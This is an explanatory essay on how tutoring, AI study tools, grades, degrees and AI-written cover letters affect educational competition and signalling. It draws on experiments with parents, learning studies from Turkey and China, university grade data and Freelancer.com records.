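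Access in China was already unequal before the ban. 김 (2026), in *없는 살림에도 학원비는 안 아껴”…전세계 사교육 열풍의 씁쓸한 현실*, summarizes figures from The Economist showing that rural students made up about a third of Peking University's intake between 1978 and 1998 and about a sixth in 2021. Their share fell faster than the rural share of the population. The same article describes poorer families in several countries spending more on tutoring without improving their children's chances of moving up. This could be because richer families have not cut back.

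### Whether AI tutors replace academies

An AI tutor that taught as well as an academy at a small fraction of the price could save Korean families a lot of money if they stopped paying for the academy. Suppose two rival families each pay 600,000 won a month for an academy, and an equally good AI tutor costs 30,000. If both switch, each saves 570,000 won and the children's ranks stay the same. The saving lasts only if an academy doesn't help a child who already has the AI tutor. If it does help, one family can get ahead by going back, and the other will follow. Both children may then learn more than before, but each family will pay 630,000 won a month, more than it did before the AI tutor.

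At least some families will probably keep paying for both academies and AI tutoring. Parents who choose more expensive tutoring to get their children ahead have little reason to give it up for a tool that every rival can afford. Academies also look after children while their parents work, which a tutoring program cannot do for a seven-year-old.

Kim and colleagues do not model AI, but a fall in the price of lessons would have roughly the opposite effect of their education tax. Parents would buy more education for each child, and the next generation would be more skilled if the lessons really taught something. The effect on births is harder to predict, because cheaper lessons would also leave families with more money.

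Poorer families would probably gain the most access, since few of them can pay for the most expensive tutoring now. That would make the competition fairer. It might also lead richer families to spend more to keep their lead, as in the contest between unequal rivals.

The official Korean figures cannot show which of these effects is stronger. In 2025, participation fell and spending per tutored pupil rose, which could mean that some families replaced academies with AI while others kept paying, or that some families ran short of money. The survey counts academies, private tutors, worksheets and paid online courses, so it may miss subscriptions to general-purpose chatbots.

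AI tutors may also weaken the rules that governments have used to limit the race. Closing times apply to academies, but a pupil can use an AI tutor at home at midnight. In China, companies including TAL Education, one of the largest tutoring firms before the 2021 ban, now sell tablets with AI tutoring built in. Sales of these devices show that parents want them, but not whether buyers spend less on human teachers. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same families before and after they buy one, or ask parents to choose, as in the experiments in the next section.

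## Parents who buy AI for their teenagers

The Korean evidence on closing times is indirect, because the researchers could see only what families spent. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents directly how much they would give up for an AI subscription for their teenager if few other teenagers used AI, and how much if most did. Parents offered more when more of their child's peers used it, yet about half said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI.

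### Why parents might buy what they would rather ban

In the model behind the experiments, parents care about how well their child does at school now, compared with other children, and about the skills the child will have later. A parent's satisfaction is

u(x, X) + β × w(h − δx, H − δX).

Here x is 1 if the child uses AI and 0 if not, and X is the share of children who use it. Without AI, the child would have skill h, and all children together would have H. Using AI lowers a child's skill by δ, and β is the weight the parent puts on the future. The first term, u, is the child's present performance. It rises if the child uses AI and falls as more of the other children use it, and it falls faster for a child who doesn't.

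Suppose an AI subscription costs $20 and a mother values the skill her son would lose by using it at $50. If all the other children use AI and he doesn't, his class rank falls, which is as bad for her as losing $100. If he uses it too, he keeps his rank. She buys the subscription because giving up $70 in money and skill is better than a $100 loss. But if no child used AI, he would have the same rank and she would be $70 better off.

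Bursztyn and colleagues call this a rat race, using the term more loosely than Akerlof does. A parent is in a rat race if she will buy AI at the going price but would rather it did not exist. This excludes a parent who values the lost skill at $90, because she won't buy AI even when everyone else does. It also excludes a parent who values the improvement in her child's work at more than $70 whatever other children do, because she has no reason to want a ban.

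The model predicts that parents will pay more for AI as more children use it, and that news of harm to skills will increase support for a ban. It is less clear what the model predicts about how such news affects bids. If the mother comes to think the lost skill is worth $70, the most she will pay falls from $50 to $30, so her bid should drop even though she still buys at $20. Bursztyn and colleagues reconcile the model with unchanged bids by assuming that a person's skills are worth more when other people are skilled too. If AI makes all children less skilled, her son's skills are worth less, so losing some of them matters less. This could cancel out the drop in her bid, but the experiments do not test whether it does.

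### Bidding for a subscription

The main experiment took place online in the spring of 2025 with 993 American parents of 13- to 18-year-olds. The parents bid on a three-month premium subscription to Anthropic's Claude, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. One parent in every hundred, chosen at random, received the subscription if her bid was higher than a cash bonus of random size, and the bonus if it was not.

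Parents therefore never paid out of their own pockets, but a high bid could cost them a bonus. The method gives them a reason to bid what the subscription is worth to them. A parent who values it at $25 but bids $15 might get a $20 bonus when she would rather have the subscription. If she bids $35, she might get the subscription when she would rather have a $30 bonus.

Each parent made four bids, one each for cases in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers told parents that only the bid for the case closest to the real share would count. Bids rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point rise in other teenagers' use, from about $17 at 20 percent to about $28 at 80 percent, an increase of more than 60 percent.

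Before bidding, all the parents read that AI improves people's performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. About half of them, chosen at random, also read a warning that high-school students with access to an AI model later scored nearly 20 percent lower on quantitative reasoning when tested without it. To see whether parents believed the warning, the researchers paid them a bonus for guessing the results of real studies of students who used AI. The warning lowered their guesses by about 16 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations. On average, these parents went from expecting AI to improve scores to expecting it to lower them.

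The warning hardly changed parents' bids. The average fell by 36 cents, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of $2.55, about a tenth of the average bid, to a rise of $1.83. But when asked whether they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, 57 percent of parents who had read the warning said yes, compared with 44 percent of the others. These answers are weaker evidence than the bids because saying yes cost parents nothing.

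### Whether peer use persuades parents that AI is good

Parents might bid more for AI when most other teenagers use it because they take that as a sign that it works. Economists call this social learning. If it explained the bids, the spending would be a sensible response to information rather than a race for rank.

If parents learn from others' use of AI that it is good, they should rate it more highly and be less keen to ban it when more teenagers use it. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in two more experiments. They asked 200 parents to imagine that either 20 or 80 percent of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was two points higher in the 80 percent group, the opposite of what we would expect from social learning. But the sample was too small to rule out a difference of more than ten points either way.

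The other experiment used real figures. Researchers told each of 674 parents that either about 40 percent or about 80 percent of teenagers in a sample of earlier respondents from their state used AI. Parents who saw the higher figure rated Claude 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale and were three percentage points less likely to support a ban, but neither difference was statistically significant. They also did not consider familiarity with AI more important for their child's future, which suggests they were not simply treating it as a skill employers will want.

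This evidence counts against social learning but does not rule it out. The higher figure raised parents' estimates of teenage AI use by only 15 points, while the bids covered a range of 60 points. If the effect on ratings grew in proportion, a 60-point rise would improve the rating by about 0.7 points, and an improvement of up to 2.2 points would be consistent with the data. So parents may have bid more partly because they thought better of the product.

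Parents' explanations give some support to the idea of a race. Of the 458 parents who wanted a ban but let their child use AI, about 20 percent gave reasons that the researchers classed as social pressure, which was the largest category. The researchers treat this as a minimum because short answers are hard to classify. But the category was broad enough to include a parent who thought a teenager should know how to use AI because it is now so common, which could be a wish for a useful skill.

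### How far to trust the bids

Only 49.9 percent of those who reached the comprehension check passed it, and the rest could not continue. The check was a single question with three possible answers. If everyone who didn't understand the bidding had guessed at random, about a quarter of all respondents would have understood it and another quarter would have passed by luck, so up to half of the remaining sample might not have known how bidding worked. The true share is probably lower, because people who misunderstand a rule tend to choose the same wrong answer. The people who dropped out may also have been less educated or less patient than those who stayed.

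In almost every region in the data, more than 70 percent of parents said that their teenager used AI, so the bid for the 80 percent scenario was nearly always the one that counted. Parents did not know this, and they rated all four scenarios as quite likely. The company also had no way to give subscriptions as gifts, so the winners received $60 in cash and a link to the sign-up page. A parent who had guessed this would have bid the full $60, so the low average bid suggests that few did.

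Answering for four scenarios in a row may also have made parents feel that their bids ought to differ. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, therefore includes a small experiment in which each of 186 parents saw only one scenario. The average bid was $17.98 when 20 percent of teenagers used AI and $26.02 when 80 percent did. This 45 percent rise is probably a better estimate than the 60 percent in the main experiment.

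The bids were also well below the $60 price. Even when 80 percent of teenagers used AI, the average bid was less than half of that, so fewer than half of the parents could have bid the full amount. By the researchers' definition, the others were not in a race at that price. Nearly 95 percent of the teenagers already used AI, mostly through free versions, so parents were bidding for an upgrade. The experiment shows that other teenagers' use makes parents want AI more, but it doesn't show that parents are already paying a lot because of it.

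The finding that warnings barely affect bids also depends on what else parents read. In a second experiment, 999 parents from the United States, Britain and Canada bid without first reading about the benefits of AI. The warning reduced their average bid by $4.22, or nearly a fifth. It lowered bids by about $2 when 20 percent of teenagers used AI and by about $6 when 80 percent did. Bids still rose with other teenagers' use, but by $1.41 for every ten percentage points instead of $2.09. Outside an experiment, parents usually hear about both benefits and risks, which is closer to the first design, but they may hear about the risks many times.

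The final version adds a stronger warning, based on a policy report's conclusion that the risks of AI in education may currently outweigh the benefits. This warning lowered the average bid, but parents who read it still bid more when more teenagers used AI. In a repeat of the main experiment, another 410 parents each saw one scenario, and the original warning again made almost no difference. A strong enough warning can apparently reduce demand, but it has not stopped parents from responding to what other families do.

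All the parents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and almost 93 percent of teenagers in the two main experiments had used AI. *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (McClain, Anderson and Sidoti, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, reports only that a majority of American teenagers use chatbots. Parents on Prolific may be more comfortable with technology than other parents, and either more or less worried about their children falling behind.

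Support for a world without AI in schools may also be less firm than it looks. In an analysis of national survey data, Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) found that 57.6 percent of parents of middle and high school students wanted material on responsible AI use in all classes. A parent could wish that AI had never reached schools and still want her child to learn to use it well now that it has. But she may not vote for an actual ban, even if she supports a hypothetical one in a survey.

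### Whether the feared harm is real

Among the experiments, the warning came from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in three groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that drew on teachers' input to give hints without giving away the answer, and the third worked without AI.

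According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without AI but scored 17 percent lower on a later test without it. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127 percent more practice problems. The hints largely removed the harm on the test, but these students did not do clearly better than those who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues think the students with the ordinary chatbot used it as a crutch.

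The test covered a topic the students had just practised in the same 90-minute session. The warning to parents called the result a decline in quantitative reasoning, which suggests a broader and longer-lasting loss than the trial measured.

The longest study of ordinary use comes from a county in central China. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils for up to 30 months while the share using AI rose from nearly zero to about 80 percent. They compared the change in pupils' scores after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it. After six months, users' homework scores were 18 percent higher, and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores on monthly exams, which they sat without AI, were 20 percent lower.

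The effect on entrance exams for high school and college was smaller, at about 5 to 7 percent on average. For pupils who had used AI for at least two years, the estimated fall was 18 percent on the college exam and 24 percent on the high school exam. Few pupils had started that early, so these two figures are much less certain than the average.

Pupils chose whether to use AI and later reported when they had started, so something else could explain part of the result. For example, the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* says children might turn to AI after their parents leave home to find work, when their marks would have dropped anyway. It concludes that such shocks probably explain little, since pupils who didn't use AI almost never had falls of 20 percent. Users and non-users also had very similar scores before the users started. The effect is still surprisingly large, given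 that the time saved on homework was only 5 or 6 percent of weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other kinds of study, and that these pupils probably let AI do other schoolwork as well.

Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished their homework faster than almost any non-user, and the losses were concentrated among these faster pupils. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from doing less of the work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which covers millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, likewise finds that students spent less time on mathematics problems after ChatGPT appeared and learned less from them.

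If AI does harm by shortening study, it should do less harm when study time is fixed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. Most of them had used ChatGPT to explain things. The 9 percent of AI users who mainly had it write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but lost that advantage when they wrote without it a week later. Students chose how to use AI, so this comparison is only suggestive.

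Contractor and Reyes also compare six experiments that steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool. In four, learners steered towards explanations, hints or taking notes scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The other two found no difference in what learners knew.

### Can an AI tutor build skill?

An AI tutor might improve learning as well as avoid harm. In a trial in Nigeria by De Simone and colleagues, published by the World Bank in 2025, teachers guided pupils through after-school English classes with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Bursztyn and colleagues cite it as evidence that structured AI tutoring improves learning. Because the pupils also had a teacher and extra lesson time, the trial provides little evidence about what a child would learn from a subscription at home.

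Two trials from September 2026 are closer to what a family might buy. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned 2,383 students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, to a human or an AI tutor, and found equivalent gains. The analysis left out students who rushed, made little effort or often switched to other tabs, so the result applies to people who are trying to learn. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils revising for GCSE science exams, taken at about 16, scored 0.33 standard deviations higher with an AI tutoring platform than with their usual revision. But 31 percent of the pupils who took the first test never took the second, and more of them were in the group without the platform, which makes the comparison less reliable.

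Some larger averages mix what students learned with the help AI gave them during the test. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticizes a review of 69 studies that reported an average improvement of 0.7 standard deviations, because much of what such studies measure is how well students perform with AI, not what they have learned. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found an average gain of only 0.14 in ten studies of programming courses, too small to distinguish from zero, and some of those studies also let students use AI during the test.

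The trials suggest that a subscription could build or erode a teenager's skills, depending mostly on whether the teenager still does the work. The experiments with parents don't show which would happen, because the researchers couldn't know how the winners' children would use the tool. The researchers tested an unrestricted chatbot, which makes it easy for teenagers to have it do their homework.

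The evidence from China also raises a problem for the idea of a race. The model assumes that AI helps a child's rank now, which could be true where homework counts towards grades. But in the Chinese county, entrance exams decide who gets a place, and pupils who handed their homework to AI did worse on those exams. They lost both skill and rank, so fear of falling behind would have been a reason to use AI less. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils and parents may not have noticed the connection because the scores fell gradually. If so, a clear warning could help even if no other family changed its behavior.

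Parents seem to distinguish between tools that teach and tools that do the work. In the final version of their study, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 202 parents about Khanmigo, a tutoring program, and Photomath, an app that solves mathematics problems. More parents wanted to ban AI tools that solve mathematics problems (56 percent) than structured tutors (39 percent). But parents' bids for the two products rose by similar amounts as more teenagers used them.

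## Grades, degrees and exams

Parents who pay to keep a teenager's marks up mostly want what the marks lead to, usually a university place and then a degree. A degree may raise a person's pay because she learned something useful, or because employers rank her above people without one. AI could reduce both benefits. A student who has it do her coursework may learn less, as the evidence from Turkey and China suggests, and employers may be less able to judge her by her grades.

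### Skill or rank

If part of a degree's value is rank, that part should shrink as more people get degrees. The People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank, argues that graduates expect a place in the upper middle class as well as a certain income, and that rising attainment automatically lowers the place a degree can secure. If a fifth of workers have degrees, all of them can be in the best-paid fifth, but if two-fifths do, at least half of them cannot be, however much they learned.

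In 2018, the sociologist Jonathan Horowitz tested whether graduates' jobs get worse when more people have degrees. He scored American occupations by the verbal, quantitative and analytic skills they use, and compared people born over 70 years. As degrees became more common, graduates lost some of their advantage and were more likely to end up in undemanding jobs. In an announcement from the American Sociological Association, Horowitz said that sending more people to college cannot solve inequality by itself, because a degree is valuable partly because some workers lack one.

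This result is shaky. A 2020 replication attempt by Huntington-Klein and colleagues, made without Horowitz's own data, found that graduates' advantage grew as degrees spread, according to FORRT's *Relative Education and the Advantage of a College Degree*, an entry in an online record of replication attempts. Furey (2021) argued in *Relative to Whom?* that the answer depends on whom graduates are compared with. People who never went to college are a smaller and probably different group than they were in 1971, so a change in the gap may come from changes in that group. Horowitz (2021) replied in *Next Steps for the Relative Education Hypothesis* that readers should treat the two sets of results as a range of possible estimates.

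The answer may also differ between countries. Di Stasio, Bol and Van de Werfhorst (2016), in *What makes education positional?*, used a 2010 survey of European countries to see how often workers had more schooling than their jobs required, and what the extra years earned them. Education behaved more like a positional good where vocational schooling was weak. A vocational qualification shows employers what someone can do, and without one, candidates have more reason to stay in school just to stay ahead of others in the queue for jobs.

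Economists who think education mainly builds skill can fairly reply to Horowitz that pay can fall as more people are trained, even when the training is useful. If a country trains twice as many electricians, their pay will probably fall, although each can still wire a house. The same goes for graduates. In 14 rich countries, according to *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality* (2019), the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers depends on whether the spread of information technology raises demand for skilled workers faster than the spread of higher education raises their supply. Both theories therefore predict that a degree will be worth less when more people have one, other things equal. But customers gain when electricians' pay falls, whereas nobody gains from the extra years of study if a degree provides only rank.

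Economists have not settled how much of the return to a degree comes from the skills it teaches and how much from what it signals to employers, because both explain equally well why graduates earn more. One test is to follow workers' pay over time. Employers gradually learn how good a worker is, so any part of a graduate's pay that reflects only a signal should fade with experience. This test is imperfect, because a first job won through a signal can teach skills that lead to better jobs later.

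### When pay rises steeply with skill

People can also spend too much on education that does make them more productive. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, assumes that pay rises exponentially with skill:

pay = A × e^(cy).

Here y is a person's skill, A is a baseline, and c, which depends on technology, measures how steeply pay rises with skill. Each extra point of skill raises pay by the same percentage, so it adds more dollars for people who already have more skill. Schooling raises a student's expected skill, but luck also matters, and skill follows a bell curve.

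The few people at the top earn so much that the average income is well above what a typical person earns. Suppose c is 0.9, the standard deviation of skill is 1, and expected skill rises with the logarithm of spending on schooling, as in Kuhle's worked case. If people choose the spending that maximizes their expected income after costs, they earn back $1.11 per dollar on average, but the median person earns back only 74 cents. Most people would have been better off spending nothing. This is a gamble rather than a positional race, because nobody's schooling lowers anyone else's pay.

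The race comes from Kuhle's further assumption that only a share α of the return to skill comes from producing more. The rest comes from being more skilled than other people, which can, for example, win someone a job at a technology company that makes monopoly profits. Each student counts the whole return when deciding how much to spend, but if everyone becomes more skilled, only the share α is left.

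Suppose α is 0.6 and a master's degree costs $8,000. The degree would raise one person's expected earnings by $10,000 if nobody else got one. If everyone gets one, each person's expected earnings rise by only about $6,000, so each is about $2,000 worse off. Someone who doesn't get one when everyone else does is even worse off, because the others' degrees lower her expected earnings by about $4,000.

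Kuhle does not estimate α, so the model shows how overinvestment could happen but not how large it is. He estimates c from American household incomes, using IQ as the measure of skill. For someone with an IQ of 115, one more point was worth about $4,500 a year in 1975 and about $16,600 in 2024, both in 2024 dollars. These figures attribute all household income inequality to IQ, which surely overstates what a point is worth. The rise is more believable than the dollar amounts, because average income has grown faster than median income since 1975. Whether AI strengthens the incentive depends on whether it makes pay rise more or less steeply with skill.

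### What AI has done to grades

Employers see a student's grades as well as her degree. Grades have a ceiling, like the letters that could not exceed quality 10. Once AI helps weaker students reach the top grade, stronger students cannot score higher.

How much this matters depends on how many more students get A's. Suppose 25 of every 100 students are strong and always get A's, and 15 of the other 75 get one too. An employer who sees an A then has a 62.5 percent chance that the student is strong. If AI helps 13 more of the weaker students get A's, the chance drops to 47 percent. If it helps only three more, the chance is still 58 percent.

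*Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) followed 319 courses at a large public university in Texas from 2018 to 2025, covering more than 500,000 grades. Chirikov used syllabuses published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, to measure what share of each course's tasks were writing or coding. After the release, the share of A's rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of such tasks than in a course with none. Most of the new A's replaced A-minuses and B-pluses. In the average course, writing and coding made up 24 percent of tasks, which implies an additional rise of about three points.

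There is fairly strong evidence that AI was doing some of the homework. Chirikov found almost no effect on grades in courses where homework counted for 30 percent of the grade or less, and an effect 16 points larger in courses where it counted for more. Grades did not change significantly in courses with more oral presentations, where AI is less help. If grades had risen because AI helped students learn, they should also have risen in courses that rely on in-class exams.

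Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, found a smaller effect at a leading Israeli university. They compared the same students' grades in courses where at least 40 percent of the grade came from presentations or work done at home with their grades in courses where at most 10 percent did. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the first group rose 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to the second, and the chance of failing fell by about 30 percent. When they matched each course with a similar one, the effect in the second year was no longer statistically significant.

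The largest study, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found the smallest effect. It examined about 1.2 million grades at a public university in the American Midwest and ranked courses by how much of the final grade in 2019 came from unsupervised work.

The pandemic complicates the comparison, because grades in the unsupervised courses fell relative to others between 2020 and 2022. If that gap would have closed without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT raised grades in a fully unsupervised course by 0.01 on a four-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the gap would have lasted, ChatGPT raised them by 0.07. Either way, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues rule out a rise above 0.11, which is less than half the step from a B-minus to a B. Average grades at the university rose by 0.14 over the same period,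 mostly continuing an older trend.

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Chirikov's estimate for average grades is only slightly above that limit, at 0.12 for a course made up entirely of writing and coding. The Midwestern sample also leaves out business, computer science and nursing, whereas business, mathematics and computing supplied about a third of the Texas courses. It relies on syllabuses that instructors mostly chose to upload, and those instructors may take more care over assessment than their colleagues.

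Employers care most about whether the right students get the high grades. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues tested this by measuring how well scores on the SAT and ACT, the American admissions tests, predict grades within a course. Before the pandemic, an extra 100 SAT points was associated with 0.21 more grade points. That link has since weakened across the university, but no more in unsupervised courses than in others, so AI is probably not the cause.

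This is only partly reassuring, because it shows that grades still reflect the ability students arrived with, which an employer could learn from the SAT score alone. Grades are also supposed to show what students learned in the course, and the test cannot detect whether they still do. More worryingly, Hausman and colleagues report that students' ranks became less consistent after ChatGPT's release. They also found that students whose first-year courses were open to AI later did slightly worse in supervised courses, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

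### Limiting the number of A's

In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in each undergraduate course to 20 percent of the students plus four, starting in the fall of 2027. According to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, a class of 150 will be allowed up to 34 A's and a seminar of ten up to six. The cap does not apply to A-minuses, and instructors can avoid it by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Faculty also voted to base honors on students' average percentile rank in their courses. The ranks will not appear on transcripts. Fortune (2026) reports that the faculty will review the policy after three years.

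AI was not the main reason for Harvard's vote to cap A's. Flat A's made up about two-thirds of the university's letter grades by then, and a dean had commissioned a report on the problem in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share of students getting A's in philosophy courses rose from 30 percent in 2015–16 to 58 percent in 2021–22, then by only eight more points over the next four years.

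A cap limits the number of As, so a student who helps a classmate with an essay might lose an A herself. In November 2026 Yale was considering a cap, and critics there said it could set students against each other. *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026), an opinion piece in The College Fix, replies that some competition is normal. A stronger reply is that students were already competing for jobs and places in graduate school, and that employers choosing among students with identical grades will rely on something else, such as internships or connections.

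The cap doesn't ensure that students do their own work. If homework still counts, limiting A's gives students more reason to use AI, because a slightly better essay is now more likely to decide who gets an A. Grading on a curve has the same weakness. Hausman and colleagues found no significant rise in grades in courses with standardized grading, but a curve holds the average down even if AI has changed which students are at the top. Rinard, who plans to apply the cap a year early, gives two written exams during class and a three-hour final in a course on happiness.

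### Moving assessment into the exam hall

In 2025, a course in organization and leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway replaced its take-home exam, which allowed any tools, with one in a supervised hall without aids. According to *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), between about 3 and 6 percent of students failed each year from 2021 to 2024, and 18.4 percent failed in 2025. The share of A's hardly changed, while B's and C's became less common.

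AI cannot be the main reason the take-home exam was easy to pass, because the failure rate was already low in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In 2025, students lost access to their notes and books as well as AI, and they had a time limit. Some may also have learned less because they had relied on AI all year. Separating these explanations would require a supervised exam from before 2022, which the course did not have.

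Few instructors at the universities with good data have gone this far. At the Midwestern university, the typical student's courses based about 60 percent of the grade on unsupervised work when ChatGPT came out, and between 50 and 63 percent in the terms since. In Israel, 40 percent of faculty told Hausman and colleagues that they had changed nothing in response to AI. Supervision takes a lot of staff time, especially for oral exams. Examining 150 students for 20 minutes each takes 50 hours.

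Some selective American universities have also brought back the admissions tests that they made optional during the pandemic. Like other supervised exams, these tests give information about students that is hard to fake with AI. After the Midwestern university stopped requiring scores, students who applied without them earned first-term grades averaging 3.53, compared with 3.68 for those who sent them. Universities can probably learn less about a student from an application essay written at home than they could before ChatGPT.

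### Entrance exams and AI glasses

University entrance exams in South Korea and China ban AI outright, and governments and companies help enforce the ban. On November 16, 2026, three days before the Korean exam, an education official showed reporters how a candidate could look at a question through AI-powered glasses and tap the frame to get help. *South Korea races to curb AI cheating ahead of college entrance exam* (Lee, 2026) reports that the prime minister told officials to make sure candidates handed in all smart devices and to keep checking during the exam. She also asked whether public Wi-Fi could be turned off at every test site.

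The day before, the top scorer in that year's national exam for tax accountants had admitted cheating with a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI. The ministry had a plan to spot glasses but was still working out how to detect cameras that small. Turning off Wi-Fi would not disconnect a phone that uses the mobile network.

In China, AI companies switched off some chatbot features, such as answering questions from photographs, during the university entrance exam in June 2025. A company loses little by doing this for a few days if its competitors do the same. If one chatbot had kept these features, anyone hoping to cheat would have had an obvious reason to use it. The measure can't stop candidates from using a model that runs on their own device.

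A ban on AI can work in an exam hall because everyone takes the test at the same time, in a place the examiners control. Examiners can collect phones and watch the candidates, so honest candidates don't lose rank by obeying. Students do homework unsupervised and at different times, so companies cannot switch off their tools while students work. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* describes experiments in which markers generally could not tell AI-written work from a student's own, so teachers cannot rely on catching AI use afterwards. If most students ignore a homework ban, it mainly hurts those who follow it. Schools may not want a complete ban at home anyway, because the same chatbot that writes an essay can also explain the topic.

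An effective ban on AI in exams protects the information in the exam score but does not reduce what families spend on preparation. Korean students have always taken the entrance exam under supervision, and their families still spend heavily on tutoring. As supervised exams come to count for more, students have less to gain from having AI do their homework and more to gain from an AI tutor, which they can still use to prepare.

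## Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Employers cannot watch applicants write cover letters at home, so few know how long a letter took or whether AI wrote it. Researchers usually lack this information too. Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short remote jobs, is an exception.

An employer on Freelancer.com posts a job, such as building a web page. Workers reply with a bid, which is the price they would charge, and a short cover letter. The site ranks the applications mostly by the workers' past performance, and the employer hires one worker or nobody. When the job ends, the employer rates the worker out of five stars. The site keeps every bid and letter and records when each worker opened the job post and applied. On April 19, 2023, it introduced a tool that writes a letter for a particular job with one click. The site records who used the tool, but employers cannot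 see this.

Researchers can therefore follow a letter from when a worker starts it to the end of the job. But the jobs are small, and many workers have public reviews from earlier ones. An employer filling a permanent post has more at stake and different evidence, so the figures may not apply to ordinary hiring.

### What a tailored letter was worth

In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. They had a language model score cover letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one responded to the job post. A letter copied almost word for word from another of the worker's applications got no points for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

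Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading a job post and writing a letter of about 90 words. Even so, employers hired the workers with the highest-scoring letters nearly four times as often as the average applicant. Galdin and Silbert calculated that a letter scoring one standard deviation higher, or about three points, improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her bid by $26. The average bid was about $150.

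Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters. Among hired workers, those whose letters were three points better were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Controlling for the time spent on the application weakened this link by about 41 percent, so the letters seem to have been useful to employers largely because they showed which workers had put effort into applying. They were a signal in Spence's sense, because writing them took effort that better workers were more willing to make.

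By the spring of 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and letters from the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9. Employers now valued a letter one standard deviation better at only $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the effect of each point on a worker's chances of being hired had fallen by almost two-thirds. Among hired workers, the score no longer predicted whether they would complete the job with a five-star rating. This last result comes from only about 1,700 jobs, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one.

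Scores for how well letters were tailored varied more than they had before ChatGPT, so employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one. But they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference. Among workers who used the site's AI tool, those who spent longer on an application got lower scores.

Other changes could explain differences between the periods before and after ChatGPT. For example, AI might have made coders' work more alike, so employers cared less about whom they hired. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found signs of this on Upwork, a similar site, using 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the types of work most exposed to AI, profile information such as education, experience and reviews became about 8 percent less important in predicting whom employers hired, relative to work with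 no exposure. Price became about 1 percent more important, and employers moved towards cheaper workers. Siddiq and Zhang saw the profiles only as they stood in March 2026, so they had to assume that most of the information had changed little.

The time a worker spent on a Freelancer.com application predicted five-star completion almost as strongly after ChatGPT as before, so differences between workers still mattered, but employers could no longer see them in the letters. If AI has made workers more interchangeable, employers lose less when they can't tell who is able, but this probably isn't the main explanation on Freelancer.com.

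### A simulated market without signals

The records do not show directly how able each worker is, so they cannot show how much worse employers' choices became. Galdin and Silbert estimated this with a model of the market before ChatGPT. A worker in the model chooses a bid b and an amount of effort e to put into the letter, so as to get the most from

P(b, e) × (b − c) − C(e, a).

P is a worker's chance of getting the job, c is the least she would accept for doing it, and C is the cost of her effort, which falls as her ability a rises. The researchers can estimate P from employers' actual choices. They then infer the values of c and a that would make each worker's bid and effort sensible.

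Suppose a worker who bids $100 has a 10 percent chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar on her bid would lower that chance by 0.2 percentage points. Bidding a dollar more would gain her 10 cents on average but lose her 0.2 percent of her profit. If $100 is her best bid, the gain and the loss must be equal, so her profit is $50 and her cost, c, is the other $50. Now suppose one more minute on the letter would raise her chance by a percentage point, which is worth 50 cents. If she stops there, she must find the effort of another minute as bad as losing 50 cents. If an extra minute is worth no more to another worker but she writes for longer, she must find the effort easier, so in the model she has higher ability.

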